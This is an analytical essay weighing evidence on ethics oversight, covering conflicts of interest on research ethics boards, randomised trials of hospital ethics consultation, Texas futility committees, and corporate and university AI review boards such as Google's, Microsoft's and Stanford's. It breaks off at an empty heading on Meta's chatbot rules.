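Nobody has measured how often a committee would have decided differently without its conflicts of interest. Klitzman calls for research into whether and how conflicts affect boards. Some of GAO's experts said there was no evidence that the usual procedures for managing conflicts lead to more ethical decisions.

A single conflicted vote probably changes very little. Approvals are often unanimous or nearly unanimous, and if a board approves a study by nine votes to one, removing a conflicted vote in favor leaves eight to one. A conflicted member could affect the decision more by speaking first, or by being the only person in the room who understands the drug being studied. One chair told Klitzman that he bars conflicted members from voting but lets them join the discussion, so they can still influence the decision in these ways.

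Comparing approval rates would not show whether one board is more lenient than another. If a university board refuses 3% of its studies and a commercial board refuses 1%, the commercial board may be more lenient, or it may receive better protocols. One hospital told GAO that it sometimes sends later-stage trials to independent boards and keeps its own doctors' studies in-house. By the time a drug reaches a later-stage trial, earlier trials have tested it and the company has had time to fix the protocol.

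Takeovers of commercial boards offer a better comparison because their dates are known. If private equity ownership makes review more lenient, a board should ask for fewer material changes after it is bought, while boards that kept their owners should show no such fall. Researchers would need each board's requests for changes from both periods, which the companies would have to release.

A blind test that sent the same protocol to both kinds of board would be more direct. One of Klitzman's interviewees recalled hearing, during multisite trials, that the university's board would reject a design that private boards would accept. That is hearsay from a member of a rival board, and almost all of his interviewees belonged to local boards and believed that commercial ones had financial conflicts.

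### The case for inside review

Members of an internal committee know things that never appear in an application. They may know that a researcher already has too many trials to run, or that the ward has too few nurses to watch patients overnight. An internal board would also have noticed that Coast's fictitious surgeon did not work at its institution. Making a board independent removes conflicts of interest but also some of this knowledge, because both come from working in the same place.

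Expertise can also come with a conflict of interest. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies and so could not review their studies. That left the board with nobody who understood the subject. Another board had a member whose research group wanted to give a drug to healthy volunteers. The plan looked "a little crazy" to the other members until he explained it. The board was still tough on his group's protocols, and the discussion did not always go his way.

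Inside boards can also more easily monitor research after approving it. In GAO's sample, four of the five inside boards routinely visited research sites or had their institution do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. But none of those four inside boards routinely visited studies they reviewed for other institutions, which suggests that their advantage comes from access rather than better motives. An outside board could get much of the benefit by paying someone local to make the visits.

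Trust is the hardest advantage to judge. Researchers may be more willing to admit a mistake to a colleague than to a company in another state, and a committee that hears about problems early can act on them. But boards also told Klitzman that they trusted researchers they knew to report conflicts. In Minnesota, the board trusted the person with the most to lose from a careful investigation. Inside committees should use what they know about colleagues to decide what to check, not as a reason to skip checking.

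Insiders should probably still provide information but have less control over the decision. A hospital's staff could tell an outside board what they know and visit the study once it starts. When a participant dies, people from outside the department should investigate, no matter who approved the study.

### Letting researchers choose an outside board

American researchers can already use an outside board if their institution signs an agreement to rely on it. GAO reported that in 2021, about 46% of non-independent boards at AAHRPP-accredited institutions relied on outside boards for more than a tenth of protocols. But university policies usually steer academic researchers to the university's own board, even when they let drug companies use commercial ones.

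The Institute for Progress wants to let federally funded researchers choose which ethics board reviews their work. Universities could not retaliate against researchers who chose an outside board, or repeat the ethics review once that board had decided. The proposal would also stop universities from paying for their boards out of grant overheads, so that researchers could see what each review costs. The institute argues that competition would make boards faster, and that a board with no ties to the university could stand up to powerful investigators.

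The case for speed is plausible. One study that used only stored tissue samples took two and a half years to get approval, and the Institute says bureaucracy, not ethical concerns, caused the delay. In a trial of flu vaccines, sites that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others. However, the Institute's main comparison of review times is between one commercial-style board, BRANY, and a single veterans' hospital from 2009 to 2011, and the Institute treats that hospital as typical on the basis of informal conversations.

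The argument about independence is weaker. Under the proposal, boards would no longer depend on the researcher's employer, but they would depend on researchers for business. A board that asked hard questions could lose applicants to one that didn't, and neither would lose anything if a participant was harmed and nobody traced the harm to the review. Some boards inside institutions already face this pressure. One director told Klitzman that drug companies send more research to boards that work quickly, though he added that the quality of review should not suffer.

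Choice would not have helped Markingson either, because the right would have belonged to the psychiatrist.

A better system would let researchers leave a slow board without choosing its replacement. A national office could randomly assign each application to an accredited outside board and pay that board a fixed fee whatever it decides. If the board rejected the application, its reasons would be passed on to any later board. Researchers could still avoid a two-year wait, but boards couldn't attract business by being lenient.

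## What hospital ethics consultation changes in patient care

Researchers have tested hospital ethics consultation in randomised trials, which they have seldom done with research committees. They randomly choose which patients' cases go to a consultant, then compare those patients with the others to estimate the effect of consultation. The results suggest that consultation can shorten the treatment of patients who go on to die, at least when people already disagree about their care, but they do not show whether it leads to better decisions.

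### How a consultation runs

*To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) lists five steps for its consultants in Taiwan. The consultant gathers the facts, clarifies disputed concepts such as futility, works out which ethical norms apply, identifies a range of morally acceptable options, and helps the people involved agree on one.

This advice is not binding, so it changes care only if the doctor, the patient or the family accepts it. In Chen's trial, the attending doctor could even decline the consultation.

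The commentary *Ethics Consults* describes ethics consultants in intensive care as communication facilitators and mediators, not experts who tell everyone what is right. If this is accurate, a good mediator with no ethics training might do as well. None of the main trials tested this, because they all compared consultation with usual care.

### The three main trials

In 2003, Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial, of 551 adults in seven American intensive care units. Nurses looked for patients whose care had led to a conflict over values or was about to, such as a family wanting to continue treatment that a doctor thought futile. A computer then assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to receive usual care.

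According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, 211 patients in the first group had a consultation, but so did 77 in the second, because staff could still ask for one. The share of patients who had a consultation differed by only 48 percentage points between the groups, so the effect of having one could be about twice as large as the difference in their outcomes.

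Chen and colleagues ran a much smaller trial in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital. Between December 2009 and April 2012, doctors and nurses asked for help with 62 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned 33 to consultation and 29 to usual care. Two patients assigned to consultation didn't have one, and four assigned to usual care did.

In San Francisco, Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested whether an ethicist could help before anyone had noticed a conflict. They randomly assigned 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care, 174 to the ethicist and 210 to usual care. *Do we understand the intervention?* explains that the ethicist reviewed each case and contacted patients, relatives and staff to look for likely sources of conflict, such as a patient who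 could no longer make decisions. If the ethicist found one, the response might be to explain the medical facts, help people talk to each other, or ask whether to attempt resuscitation.

In the table, the result with consultation comes first in each pair:

| | Schneiderman | Chen | Andereck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 551 | 62 | 384 |
| What led to the consultation | A conflict, present or imminent | A request from a doctor or nurse | Five days in intensive care |
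| Died in hospital | 63% v 58% | 79% v 72% | 32% v 25% |
| Whose stay the next rows describe | Patients who died | All patients (medians) | Patients who died |
| Days in hospital | 8.7 v 11.6 | 25 v 70 | 23 v 21 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.4 v 7.9 | 17 v 30 | 11 v 11 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 v 8.2 | Not reported | 14.6 v 13.7 |

The three reductions in days that Schneiderman found were statistically significant, but a fourth, in days of artificial feeding, was not. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that consultation made no difference to the outcomes of patients who survived.

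Consultation probably didn't cause most of the 45-day difference in hospital stay that Chen found. Counted from the start of the conflict, the median stay was 7 days with consultation and 21 with usual care, a difference of 14 days. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but the patients in usual care had apparently been in hospital much longer before the conflict began. With only 62 patients, such an imbalance can easily arise by chance.

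Chen and colleagues also reported a consensus about the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group and 7 of the 29 in usual care. However, they defined consensus differently for the two groups. In usual care, the family and staff had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, someone only had to follow one of the options the consultant had called acceptable, so it would seem to count as consensus even if a doctor did this over the family's objections. The researchers also relied only on reports from staff, who knew which patients had seen a consultant.

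Andereck's result is easier to explain, because most patients who spend five days in intensive care may have no ethical conflict for a consultant to resolve. His trial was also too small to contradict Schneiderman's, since only 108 of its patients died, compared with 329 in Schneiderman's. Patients who died in the ethicist's group spent 0.9 more days on a ventilator, and the reported p-value of 0.74 implies a margin of error of roughly five days either way. The 1.7-day reduction that Schneiderman found is well within that margin.

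### Deaths, days of dying and length of stay

Mortality, days of treatment among patients who die, and total length of stay are easy to confuse. Suppose three patients would each spend 30 days in hospital without a consultation, after which Ana would die and Ben and Carl would go home. With a consultation, Ana's and Ben's families choose comfort care, and both patients die on day 10. Carl goes home on day 10 because the consultant has settled an argument between his daughters about who may decide for him.

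The average length of stay falls by 20 days. It would have fallen just as much if all three had died on day 10 or all three had gone home that day. The average stay among patients who die also falls by 20 days, from Ana's original 30 to the 10 she and Ben now spend. Only mortality shows that Ben lost his life. None of these figures shows whether Ana wanted to stop, or whether Ben would have thought his recovery worth the ordeal.

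More patients died in the consultation group of Schneiderman's trial, so some of the shorter stays might belong to people who would otherwise have lived. But the extra deaths can't explain most of the difference in stays. The consultation group had about 14 more deaths than it would have had at the other group's rate. Even if all 14 patients had died on the day they enrolled, the average stay among patients who died would have been 10.7 days in the consultation group, compared with 11.6 in the other group, and it was actually 8.7.

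More patients died with consultation than without it in all three trials. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Schneiderman's figures are compatible with anything from 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 13 more. A rough pooling of the three trials gives about six more deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 12. Including an earlier trial by Schneiderman's team, which this calculation omits, might change the result. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, which summarises other reviews, reports that ethics consultation does not affect mortality.

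A higher death rate would not necessarily mean that consultation had failed. If a woman has said she never wants to live on a ventilator, and the consultant persuades her doctors to follow her wishes, the consultation has succeeded even though she dies in hospital. But researchers would need to know what she had said to count it as a success.

Schneiderman and colleagues called life-sustaining treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital, because it had failed to achieve a fundamental goal of medicine. This definition can be applied only once the outcome is known. If ten patients each have a 30% chance of surviving on a ventilator, about three will go home and seven will die. The definition would class ventilation as nonbeneficial for the seven who died, although it was an equally reasonable choice for all ten when it was started.

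### Why the reviews disagree

Two reviews published a year apart seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 16 studies. Consultation was associated with intensive care stays that were 4.65 days shorter on average and with about four times the odds of reaching a consensus. Of 435 people asked, 383 found it helpful.

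The following year, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that nobody could be certain whether consultation works. Its review, *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, covers four randomised trials with 1,165 patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on consensus and satisfaction as very low.

Part of the difference comes from which studies each team accepted. Au and colleagues also accepted non-randomised studies. Without randomisation, patients who get a consultation differ from those who don't, often because their cases are harder, and this is difficult to adjust for. Au and colleagues' estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the reduction in intensive care stay runs from 0.44 to 8.86 days, and the one for the odds ratio for consensus runs from 1.01, which is practically no effect, to 16.55.

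The reviewers also examined different outcomes. Cochrane looked for effects on moral distress, patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions, and decisional conflict (how torn people feel about a choice), but the trials had not directly measured any of these. Length of stay was not among Cochrane's main outcomes. So one can accept both reviews and believe that consultation probably shortens some stays in intensive care, without knowing whether it makes patients' lives or deaths better.

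Other pooled results suggest a smaller effect than Au's. The summary of reviews on intensive care gives a reduction of 1.21 days for ethics consultation. It also describes a review of interventions to help relatives make decisions, including some ethics consultations. These interventions shortened intensive care by about two days among patients who died but made no difference across all patients. Reporting only the two-day figure would overstate their effect.

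No randomised trial since 2020 appears to have tested ethics consultation on individual patients' cases. Researchers have instead tested ways of changing how staff work. *Effects of ethics communication in health care* reports a trial that randomly assigned five of nine hospital wards to hold group discussions of ethical problems, and measured moral distress and ethical climate among the staff. *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalised patients* (Benoit, Vanheule and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan in Belgium to coach doctors whose patients may be getting too much treatment, starting at different times for different groups. Piers, Dillen and colleagues (2025) then studied how the coaching worked in practice on ten wards. Neither project can show whether calling in a consultant changes what happens to a particular patient.

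### Savings, deference and better decisions

Critics object that a shorter stay shows only that the hospital saved money. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that lowering costs is not a goal of ethics consultation. A consultant who talked every family into accepting the doctor's opinion would also shorten stays, and so would score well in a trial that measured length of stay.

Some evidence suggests that consultation suits staff better than families. In one of the trials that Cochrane reviewed, 86% of doctors and nurses in the intervention group rated the care highly, compared with 81% in the control group. Among patients and their representatives, 75% rated it highly in the intervention group and 84% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Au and colleagues found that 113 of 431 relatives and staff reported more stress or disagreed with the consultant's recommendations.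 Patients and relatives seldom request a consultation, according to *Competing World Views, Professional Norms, and Conscience*, so clinicians usually decide when to bring in a consultant.

Defenders of ethics consultation can reply that many patients do not want to spend their last week on a ventilator and might choose to end treatment sooner. In Schneiderman's trial, relatives said they had not felt coerced, and at least 80% of the people interviewed afterwards found the consultation helpful. These findings are reassuring, but satisfaction is a poor test of advice, because doctors and families may judge a consultant by whether he agreed with them rather than by whether he was right.

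Who asked for consultations is better evidence against simple deference. Nurses made 37 of the 62 requests in Taiwan. When members of the medical team disagreed with each other, the attending doctor made only 3 of the 16 requests. Consultation evidently gave nurses a way to question a plan that the senior doctor saw no need to discuss.

Consultants also change decisions other than when to stop treatment. In one of the 48 studies reviewed in *Clinical ethics consultations*, consultations changed patients' care in at least half of the cases about whether an adult was competent to refuse treatment or who should decide for one who wasn't competent. Some consultations persuaded doctors to override parents whose choices seemed to go against their child's interests. Few changed the use of laboratory tests or limb restraints for dying patients.

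This is enough to reject the idea that consultants only do what doctors want, but it doesn't make length of stay a good measure of ethics. A trial could test for deference directly. Before each consultation, someone outside the dispute would write down what the doctor wanted, what the family wanted and whatever anyone knew of the patient's wishes. Afterwards, the researchers would check which of these the care had moved towards. If it moved towards the doctor's position in 90 of 100 disputes, including most of those where the patient was known to want something else, the critics would be right, however short the stays were.

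### Whether consultants would give the same advice

No case in the three main trials was given to two consultants, so the results cannot show how much the advice depends on who gives it. There are reasons to expect it to vary. In 25 of the 48 studies in *Clinical ethics consultations*, the consultants' training or experience was missing or unclear. Some consultants recommended a course of action, while others only led a discussion. In one study, they wrote a memorandum without discussing the case with anyone involved.

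Some variation in consultants' advice would do no harm. If one consultant suggests another family meeting and a second suggests a week's trial of treatment, both may be right, since their job is to identify a range of acceptable options. Disagreement about whether doctors may stop the ventilator is more serious, because a patient's life could depend on which consultant was on duty.

Hospitals could measure agreement between consultants cheaply. Ten consultants could each read the same 30 case summaries and mark which options were acceptable, and researchers could calculate their agreement beyond chance with kappa, as they have for research committees. Recordings of real meetings would make a better test, because written summaries would leave out much of what a consultant learns by talking to a family. In the meantime, researchers could compare the seven units in Schneiderman's data. If stays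 became shorter at only two or three of them, the result may have depended on particular consultants, although the units differed in other ways too.

### Texas committees with formal power

*US State Statutes Addressing Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* found that 49 of 51 statutes explicitly support letting clinicians decline some life-sustaining treatment. In Texas, the Advance Directives Act of 1999 gives hospital committees a formal role in these decisions. A doctor who considers life-sustaining treatment inappropriate can take the dispute to an ethics or medical committee. If the committee agrees, the hospital must continue treatment for a fixed period while it looks for another provider willing to take over. If it finds none, the hospital may stop treatment over the family's objections, and the doctor has legal immunity. The family can ask a court for more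 time, but must show that a willing provider can probably be found, according to Pope (2010), a law professor who studies these disputes.

Committees have sided with the doctors more often than not. In a survey of Texas hospitals covering 1999 to 2004, 40 hospitals reported 256 cases, and the committee agreed that the treatment was inappropriate in 178 of them (70%). Some disputes end before a committee decides, so the other 78 cases were not necessarily disagreements. Fewer than half of the surveyed hospitals gave usable answers.

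Robert Truog, a Harvard professor of medical ethics, warned in 2007 that the Texas process risked becoming a "rubber-stamp mechanism". He pointed out that the ethics committee at Baylor Health Care System had agreed with the clinical team in 43 of 47 cases (91%) over two years, according to First Things' *NEJM Commentary Against Futile Care Theory* (2007).

But Pope's breakdown shows that ordinary ethics counselling resolved 37 of those 47 cases without a formal review. The committee formally reviewed the other ten, siding with the doctors in six (60%) and rejecting their view in four. The figure of 43 seems to combine those six with the 37 that counselling resolved. The committee therefore did not rubber-stamp the doctors' views in contested cases, though ten cases are very few.

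Even a rate of 91% would be hard to interpret, because doctors may refer only the clearest cases. An outside panel would have to judge the same cases without knowing the outcome before anyone could tell whether a hospital's committee favours its colleagues.

The committee's approval also had less effect on treatment than its legal power suggests. The law lets a doctor stop treatment once the committee agrees, but does not require it. At Baylor, three of the six families agreed to stop treatment before the waiting period ended, and the other three patients died during it. In the statewide survey, hospitals stopped treatment after the waiting period for 33 patients, but continued treating 45 others despite the committee's decision.

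Truog (2009), in *Medical Futility*, argues that the law gives doctors "virtually absolute authority" over patients, because futility is usually a judgement about values. Medical school doesn't teach doctors whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival is worth taking. *Surrogate Wars* makes a similar point about a man with advanced dementia whose doctor called further treatment futile. Treatment had worked well enough for him to return to his nursing home twice, so the doctor was really objecting to the life it preserved.

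Two cases show how much can depend on the courts. In March 2005 a judge allowed Texas Children's Hospital to stop treating Sun Hudson, a baby with a fatal form of dwarfism, over his mother's objections, and he died the next day. In 2019 a committee in Fort Worth sided with doctors who wanted to stop treating Tinslee Lewis, a baby with a severe heart defect. Her mother went to court, treatment continued, and in April 2022 Tinslee went home with a portable ventilator. Her case is a good reason not to make a committee's decision final when a mistake cannot be reversed. It does not prove that the committee was wrong given what it knew, especially as the doctors believed the treatment was hurting her.

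Pope (2016) concluded that the Texas process was "far more efficient than it is fair". The legislature changed it in 2023. Families now get seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days afterwards instead of 10. The treating doctors cannot attend the committee's private session, according to the Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023). That should make it easier for members to disagree with a colleague.

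The new law also lists factors for committees to consider, including whether treatment would merely prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, or contradict the patient's documented wishes. Committees may not judge the patient's quality of life, and under the law a decision based on the listed factors does not count as such a judgement. It is hard to see how anyone could weigh a patient's pain against the benefit of staying alive without judging quality of life.

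Hospitals must now report each use of the process to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) lists no reports for the first four months, from September to December 2023. Later reports also show almost no hospitals using the process, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026). The decline may have started before the new rules, since 94 hospitals in a survey published in 2020 had used the process only four times in two years.

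The blog gives four possible explanations. Hospitals may be settling disputes through better communication, or failing to report them. Families may be giving in because they know the hospital would win, or doctors may be giving in because the process is slow and brings bad publicity.

If families give in because they expect to lose, the committees are powerful even though they rarely meet. But if doctors give in to avoid the process, the committees' power to approve stopping treatment has little practical effect, and patients may receive more treatment than they would under a simpler rule. The state's reports do not show which explanation is right, because a hospital has to report a dispute only after it gives the family written notice of a committee meeting. To find out, hospitals would need to record earlier disputes too, including who changed their mind and why.

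## AI review boards with the power to refuse or hold a project

AI review boards have refused projects, held them back for years and attached conditions to their release. But nearly all the detailed examples come from the companies that run the boards, and these companies seldom say how many projects their boards approved.

### Four decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In 2021, Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* described decisions by four internal committees at three companies, based on interviews with the companies' own AI ethics chiefs:

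| | Google Cloud | Google as a whole | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A committee that reviews deals, known as Lemonaid | Advanced Technology Review Council | Sensitive Uses panel | AI Ethics Board |
| Members | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Over a dozen top executives and engineers | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | About 20 department leaders |
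| Proposal | Help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | New services that read emotions | Software that imitates a voice from a short sample | Adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings |
| Main concern | Past data could lead the system to repeat discrimination | Facial cues mean different things in different cultures | Uses such as political deepfakes | Manual checks would be enough, and less intrusive |
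| Result | Refused in October 2020 | Held back in 2020 | Fully released in February 2021, with restrictions | Refused early in the COVID-19 pandemic |

The credit decision is the best evidence that a board changed what its company did. Google Cloud wanted a foothold in AI credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but the committee voted unanimously against the project. The company's lawyers might have stopped it later, though Reuters reported nothing to suggest that anyone else was about to.

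The committee also adopted a policy of skipping every deal related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. That policy may have mattered more than the refusal. Sales staff who know about it have no reason to bring the next lender's request to the committee, so the deals it prevents would not be recorded as refusals. The committee presented the policy as a hold rather than a permanent ban, telling the sales team that the unit hoped to build credit applications someday. The interviews took place less than a year after the vote, too soon to show whether the policy lasted. The financial firm could also have taken its idea to another supplier, in which case the refusal changed Google's conduct but did little for loan applicants.

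Google's company-wide council ruled only on new emotion-reading services. Since 2015 the company had offered a service that sorted photos of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. After the ruling, a second Google Cloud committee put that service under review. If facial cues are too unreliable across cultures to justify a new product, the same objection applies to the old one. But withdrawing a product disrupts existing customers, whereas holding one back forgoes only the revenue it might have earned, so boards probably have more influence before a launch than after it.

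Microsoft's panel spent more than two years debating the voice software, which could help people with impaired speech but could also be used to fake statements by politicians. The company eventually released it on condition that Microsoft verified the consent of anyone whose voice was copied, and that a team including staff trained in its AI policies approved each purchase. These conditions were material because they made it harder to imitate someone without permission. The delay also meant that patients who could have used the software had to wait. It is less clear who made the decision, since the panel consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

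IBM's refusal is the hardest to interpret. Six months after its board turned down the client, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service. If the company was already planning this, the board refused a project that would soon have ended anyway, much like the insurer's board that rejected a fraud program after finance had cancelled it. But the board's discussion may have helped persuade IBM to drop the service.

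### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The officials who described these decisions had helped make them or worked closely with the people who did. Tracy Pizzo Frey sat on both Google Cloud committees, and Christina Montgomery co-chaired IBM's board. They were well placed to know what happened, but they had an interest in choosing cases that made their boards look principled. Individual cases also don't show how often a board refuses proposals.

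The accounts still show that a board made up entirely of insiders can turn down business its company wants. They include product names, dates and, in one case, a vote, and a company that invented such details would risk being contradicted by its own staff. The accounts are almost no help in estimating how often boards turn down such business.

Rights activists told Reuters that companies alone should not make decisions with such broad consequences. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought transparent, independent company committees could be the best solution, but unrealistic. Google's council shows the difficulty. Its dozen top executives can enforce a refusal, which a committee of junior volunteers may be unable to do, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue and could reverse the refusal when the market changes.

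Competition adds to the pressure. Bill Foster, a US congressman, pointed out that companies asked to give up profits for society's sake will ask about their shareholders and competitors. He favoured laws that bind every vendor. The three companies said they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible.

### Microsoft's newer figures

Microsoft staff must report a project to the company's Sensitive Uses programme if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has handled since 2019, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft also counted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products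 and features in the same 12 months.

These figures measure the reviewers' workload. The part of the report on release decisions does not include how many projects the reviewers refused, how many teams withdrew, or how many products changed as a result. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy some specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but that statement doesn't include a refusal rate. England's research ethics committees publish how many applications they approve, query and refuse. Similar figures from Microsoft would at least show outsiders how many of the 450 reviews led to refusals.

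Nearly 30% of the latest cases were systems built for particular customers, the kind of deal that Google Cloud's committee turned down. A breakdown of outcomes for these cases would be especially informative, because refusing one means disappointing a paying client. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, which can act on a user's behalf.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that a Sensitive Uses review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. In one case, the reviewers of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, were concerned that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet their requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and blocked drafts from being added to a patient's record until the radiologist had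 reviewed and signed them.

This is a real safeguard, since an error reaches the record only if a doctor misses it. But radiologists are already responsible for the reports they sign, and hospitals might have refused to buy a tool that bypassed them. To know what the review added, one would need to see the product team's design from before the review began.

In the other cases too, Microsoft describes measures that reduce risk but does not separate the ones its reviewers demanded from the ones its product teams would have chosen themselves. In 2024, three years after it released the voice-imitation software, it reviewed a voice feature for its Copilot assistant. The product team added a mechanism to block any output that strayed too far from the voices on offer. In 2026 Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings in a user's work account. The agent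 needs explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the main worries were unreliable sources and missing information. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, for example, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. It then released the product only to selected American adults.

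Microsoft did publish test results with and without a safeguard for one of its small models, Phi-4 Multimodal. Without the safeguard, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of prompts. An instruction not to do so cut this to 0.4%. The safeguard worked in those tests, but the results don't show whether a reviewer or an engineer thought of it. Readers could judge the reviewers' influence much better if Microsoft published such figures for Sensitive Uses cases, along with who had asked for each change.

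### Boards in health care and finance

Company announcements don't cover every review board. Hadley and colleagues included some unpublicised boards in their interview study by promising anonymity to the people and organisations involved. Five of the eight boards they found could decide whether an algorithm went ahead.

Only four of the eight boards had a definite measure of success. One health board counted its approvals and the problems it caught before deployment, and another counted registered tools, reviews and their outcomes. One finance board tracked findings that developers had not resolved on time, while the other relied on the absence of public failures. None of the three boards without decision power had settled on a measure. No interviewee could give a threshold for success.

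Some of these measures would mislead management. A board can raise its number of approvals by being lenient. A bank with harmless models will have no public failures even if its board never reviews them. The number of problems caught before deployment is a much better measure, but it depends on how the board defines a problem, and developers might have caught some of them anyway. Two interviewees from health and finance wanted to start tracking these problems properly.

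The lack of good measures can also threaten reviewers' jobs. One interviewee said responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired, because companies judged them by metrics designed for people who write code. Such metrics would not count a harmful launch that a reviewer prevented.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more impactful forms of internal AI governance. This reasonably summarises what practitioners believe, but the interviews could not test whether boards change decisions. The researchers contacted 35 people through conferences, social media and personal referrals, and interviewed 17. Seven interviewees whose organisations had no board thought one would be promising, which shows that the idea is popular among people who work on AI. Six interviewees named enforcement as a challenge, particularly where the board could not stop a project.

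Four organisations, three of which also had a board, gave one official the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility but worried about conflicts of interest, overwork, and what would happen when the official left. A board spreads these risks but is usually slower. However, one finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month.

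All four interviewees in health care said their organisation had a review board, and three of those boards could refuse a tool. One board brought in a health equity expert or the chair of the institution's research ethics committee when needed. Three interviewees worked in industry and one at an academic organisation, so their boards may not be typical of those in hospitals. Hadley and colleagues give no refusal rates for these boards either.

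The three health boards with power also used different voting rules, so hospitals with equally cautious reviewers could refuse very different numbers of tools. Suppose each of ten members would object to 5% of tools, independently of the others. A board that required unanimous approval would block about 40% of tools, while one that required a simple majority would block almost none. Real members persuade each other, so the gap would usually be smaller.

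### Stanford's hold on grant money

Stanford University gave an AI review board some power without a law or control over a product launch. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its Ethics and Society Review, which considers the risks of AI research to society. Most AI research at Stanford falls outside the remit of the university's IRB because it studies algorithms rather than people. Researchers need money, so the review's designers persuaded an institute that funds AI research to withhold its grants until the review was complete.

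Applicants write a statement of at least a page about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explain how their design will reduce them. The institute first selects, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The full panel discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond before it will recommend funding. The first comments are anonymous, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. The institute makes the final decision, so the panel can delay a grant but cannot refuse one.

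In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (39% of the total), and eventually supported all 41.

Some responses contained specific commitments. One large project planned to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to engage. The researchers promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students. The first promise is a material change if the researchers keep it, because it affects what the tutors are for.

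Another team was working on noninvasive ways to detect stress at work. The researchers warned that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance but proposed no specific safeguards, so the panel asked which design features would address the risk. The researchers explained how they would protect their data and agreed to describe the importance of privacy in every paper from the project. Those descriptions are a weaker safeguard, because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore them. The panel also has no power over companies that later copy the work, because Stanford can withhold money only from its own researchers.

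Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants afterwards, and 58% of those who answered said the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those from whom the review panel had asked for a response. These figures measure what researchers believed, and influence could mean anything from a new research question to a slightly different emphasis. Nobody compared the original designs with the final ones, or with similar projects that had skipped the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge having no record of the researchers' attitudes and behaviour before the review.

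The sample adds more uncertainty because researchers on only 23 of the 35 seed projects replied. If the review influenced 58% of those projects, the share for all 35 could be anywhere from about 38% to about 72%, depending on how many of the other 12 it influenced. The survey left out the six large grants, although the panel had questioned every one of them. A few participants said they had applied to the programme partly because of the review, so they may have been more receptive than most researchers.

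The interviews are more informative than the survey. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made. One changed how the team worked with local experts, and an engineer said the team might reorganise its entire project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape their work later. Five saw no change in their design, and the last said the panel's advice came too late because the team had already collected its data. Four in 16 is much lower than 58%, but it may underestimate the eventual effect because many projects had barely begun.

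There is also some direct evidence that expecting a review can change what a team does, and such evidence is rare in research on ethics review. One engineer recalled that the team had spent time thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. The team did this before anyone on the panel had read the proposal.

The panel was better at finding risks than at suggesting what to do about them. Its members raised new risks on 26 of the 35 seed projects, most often harm to particular groups, but suggested specific ways to reduce risks on only six. Several researchers wanted more of this guidance. One researcher in medicine said the hard part was deciding how important a particular ethical concern was, and that the review had not helped.

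Companies could copy the method by withholding something else that teams need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest withholding permission to hire staff or interns. This might be easier to enforce early in a project than after engineers have spent a year building the product and customers are waiting for it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

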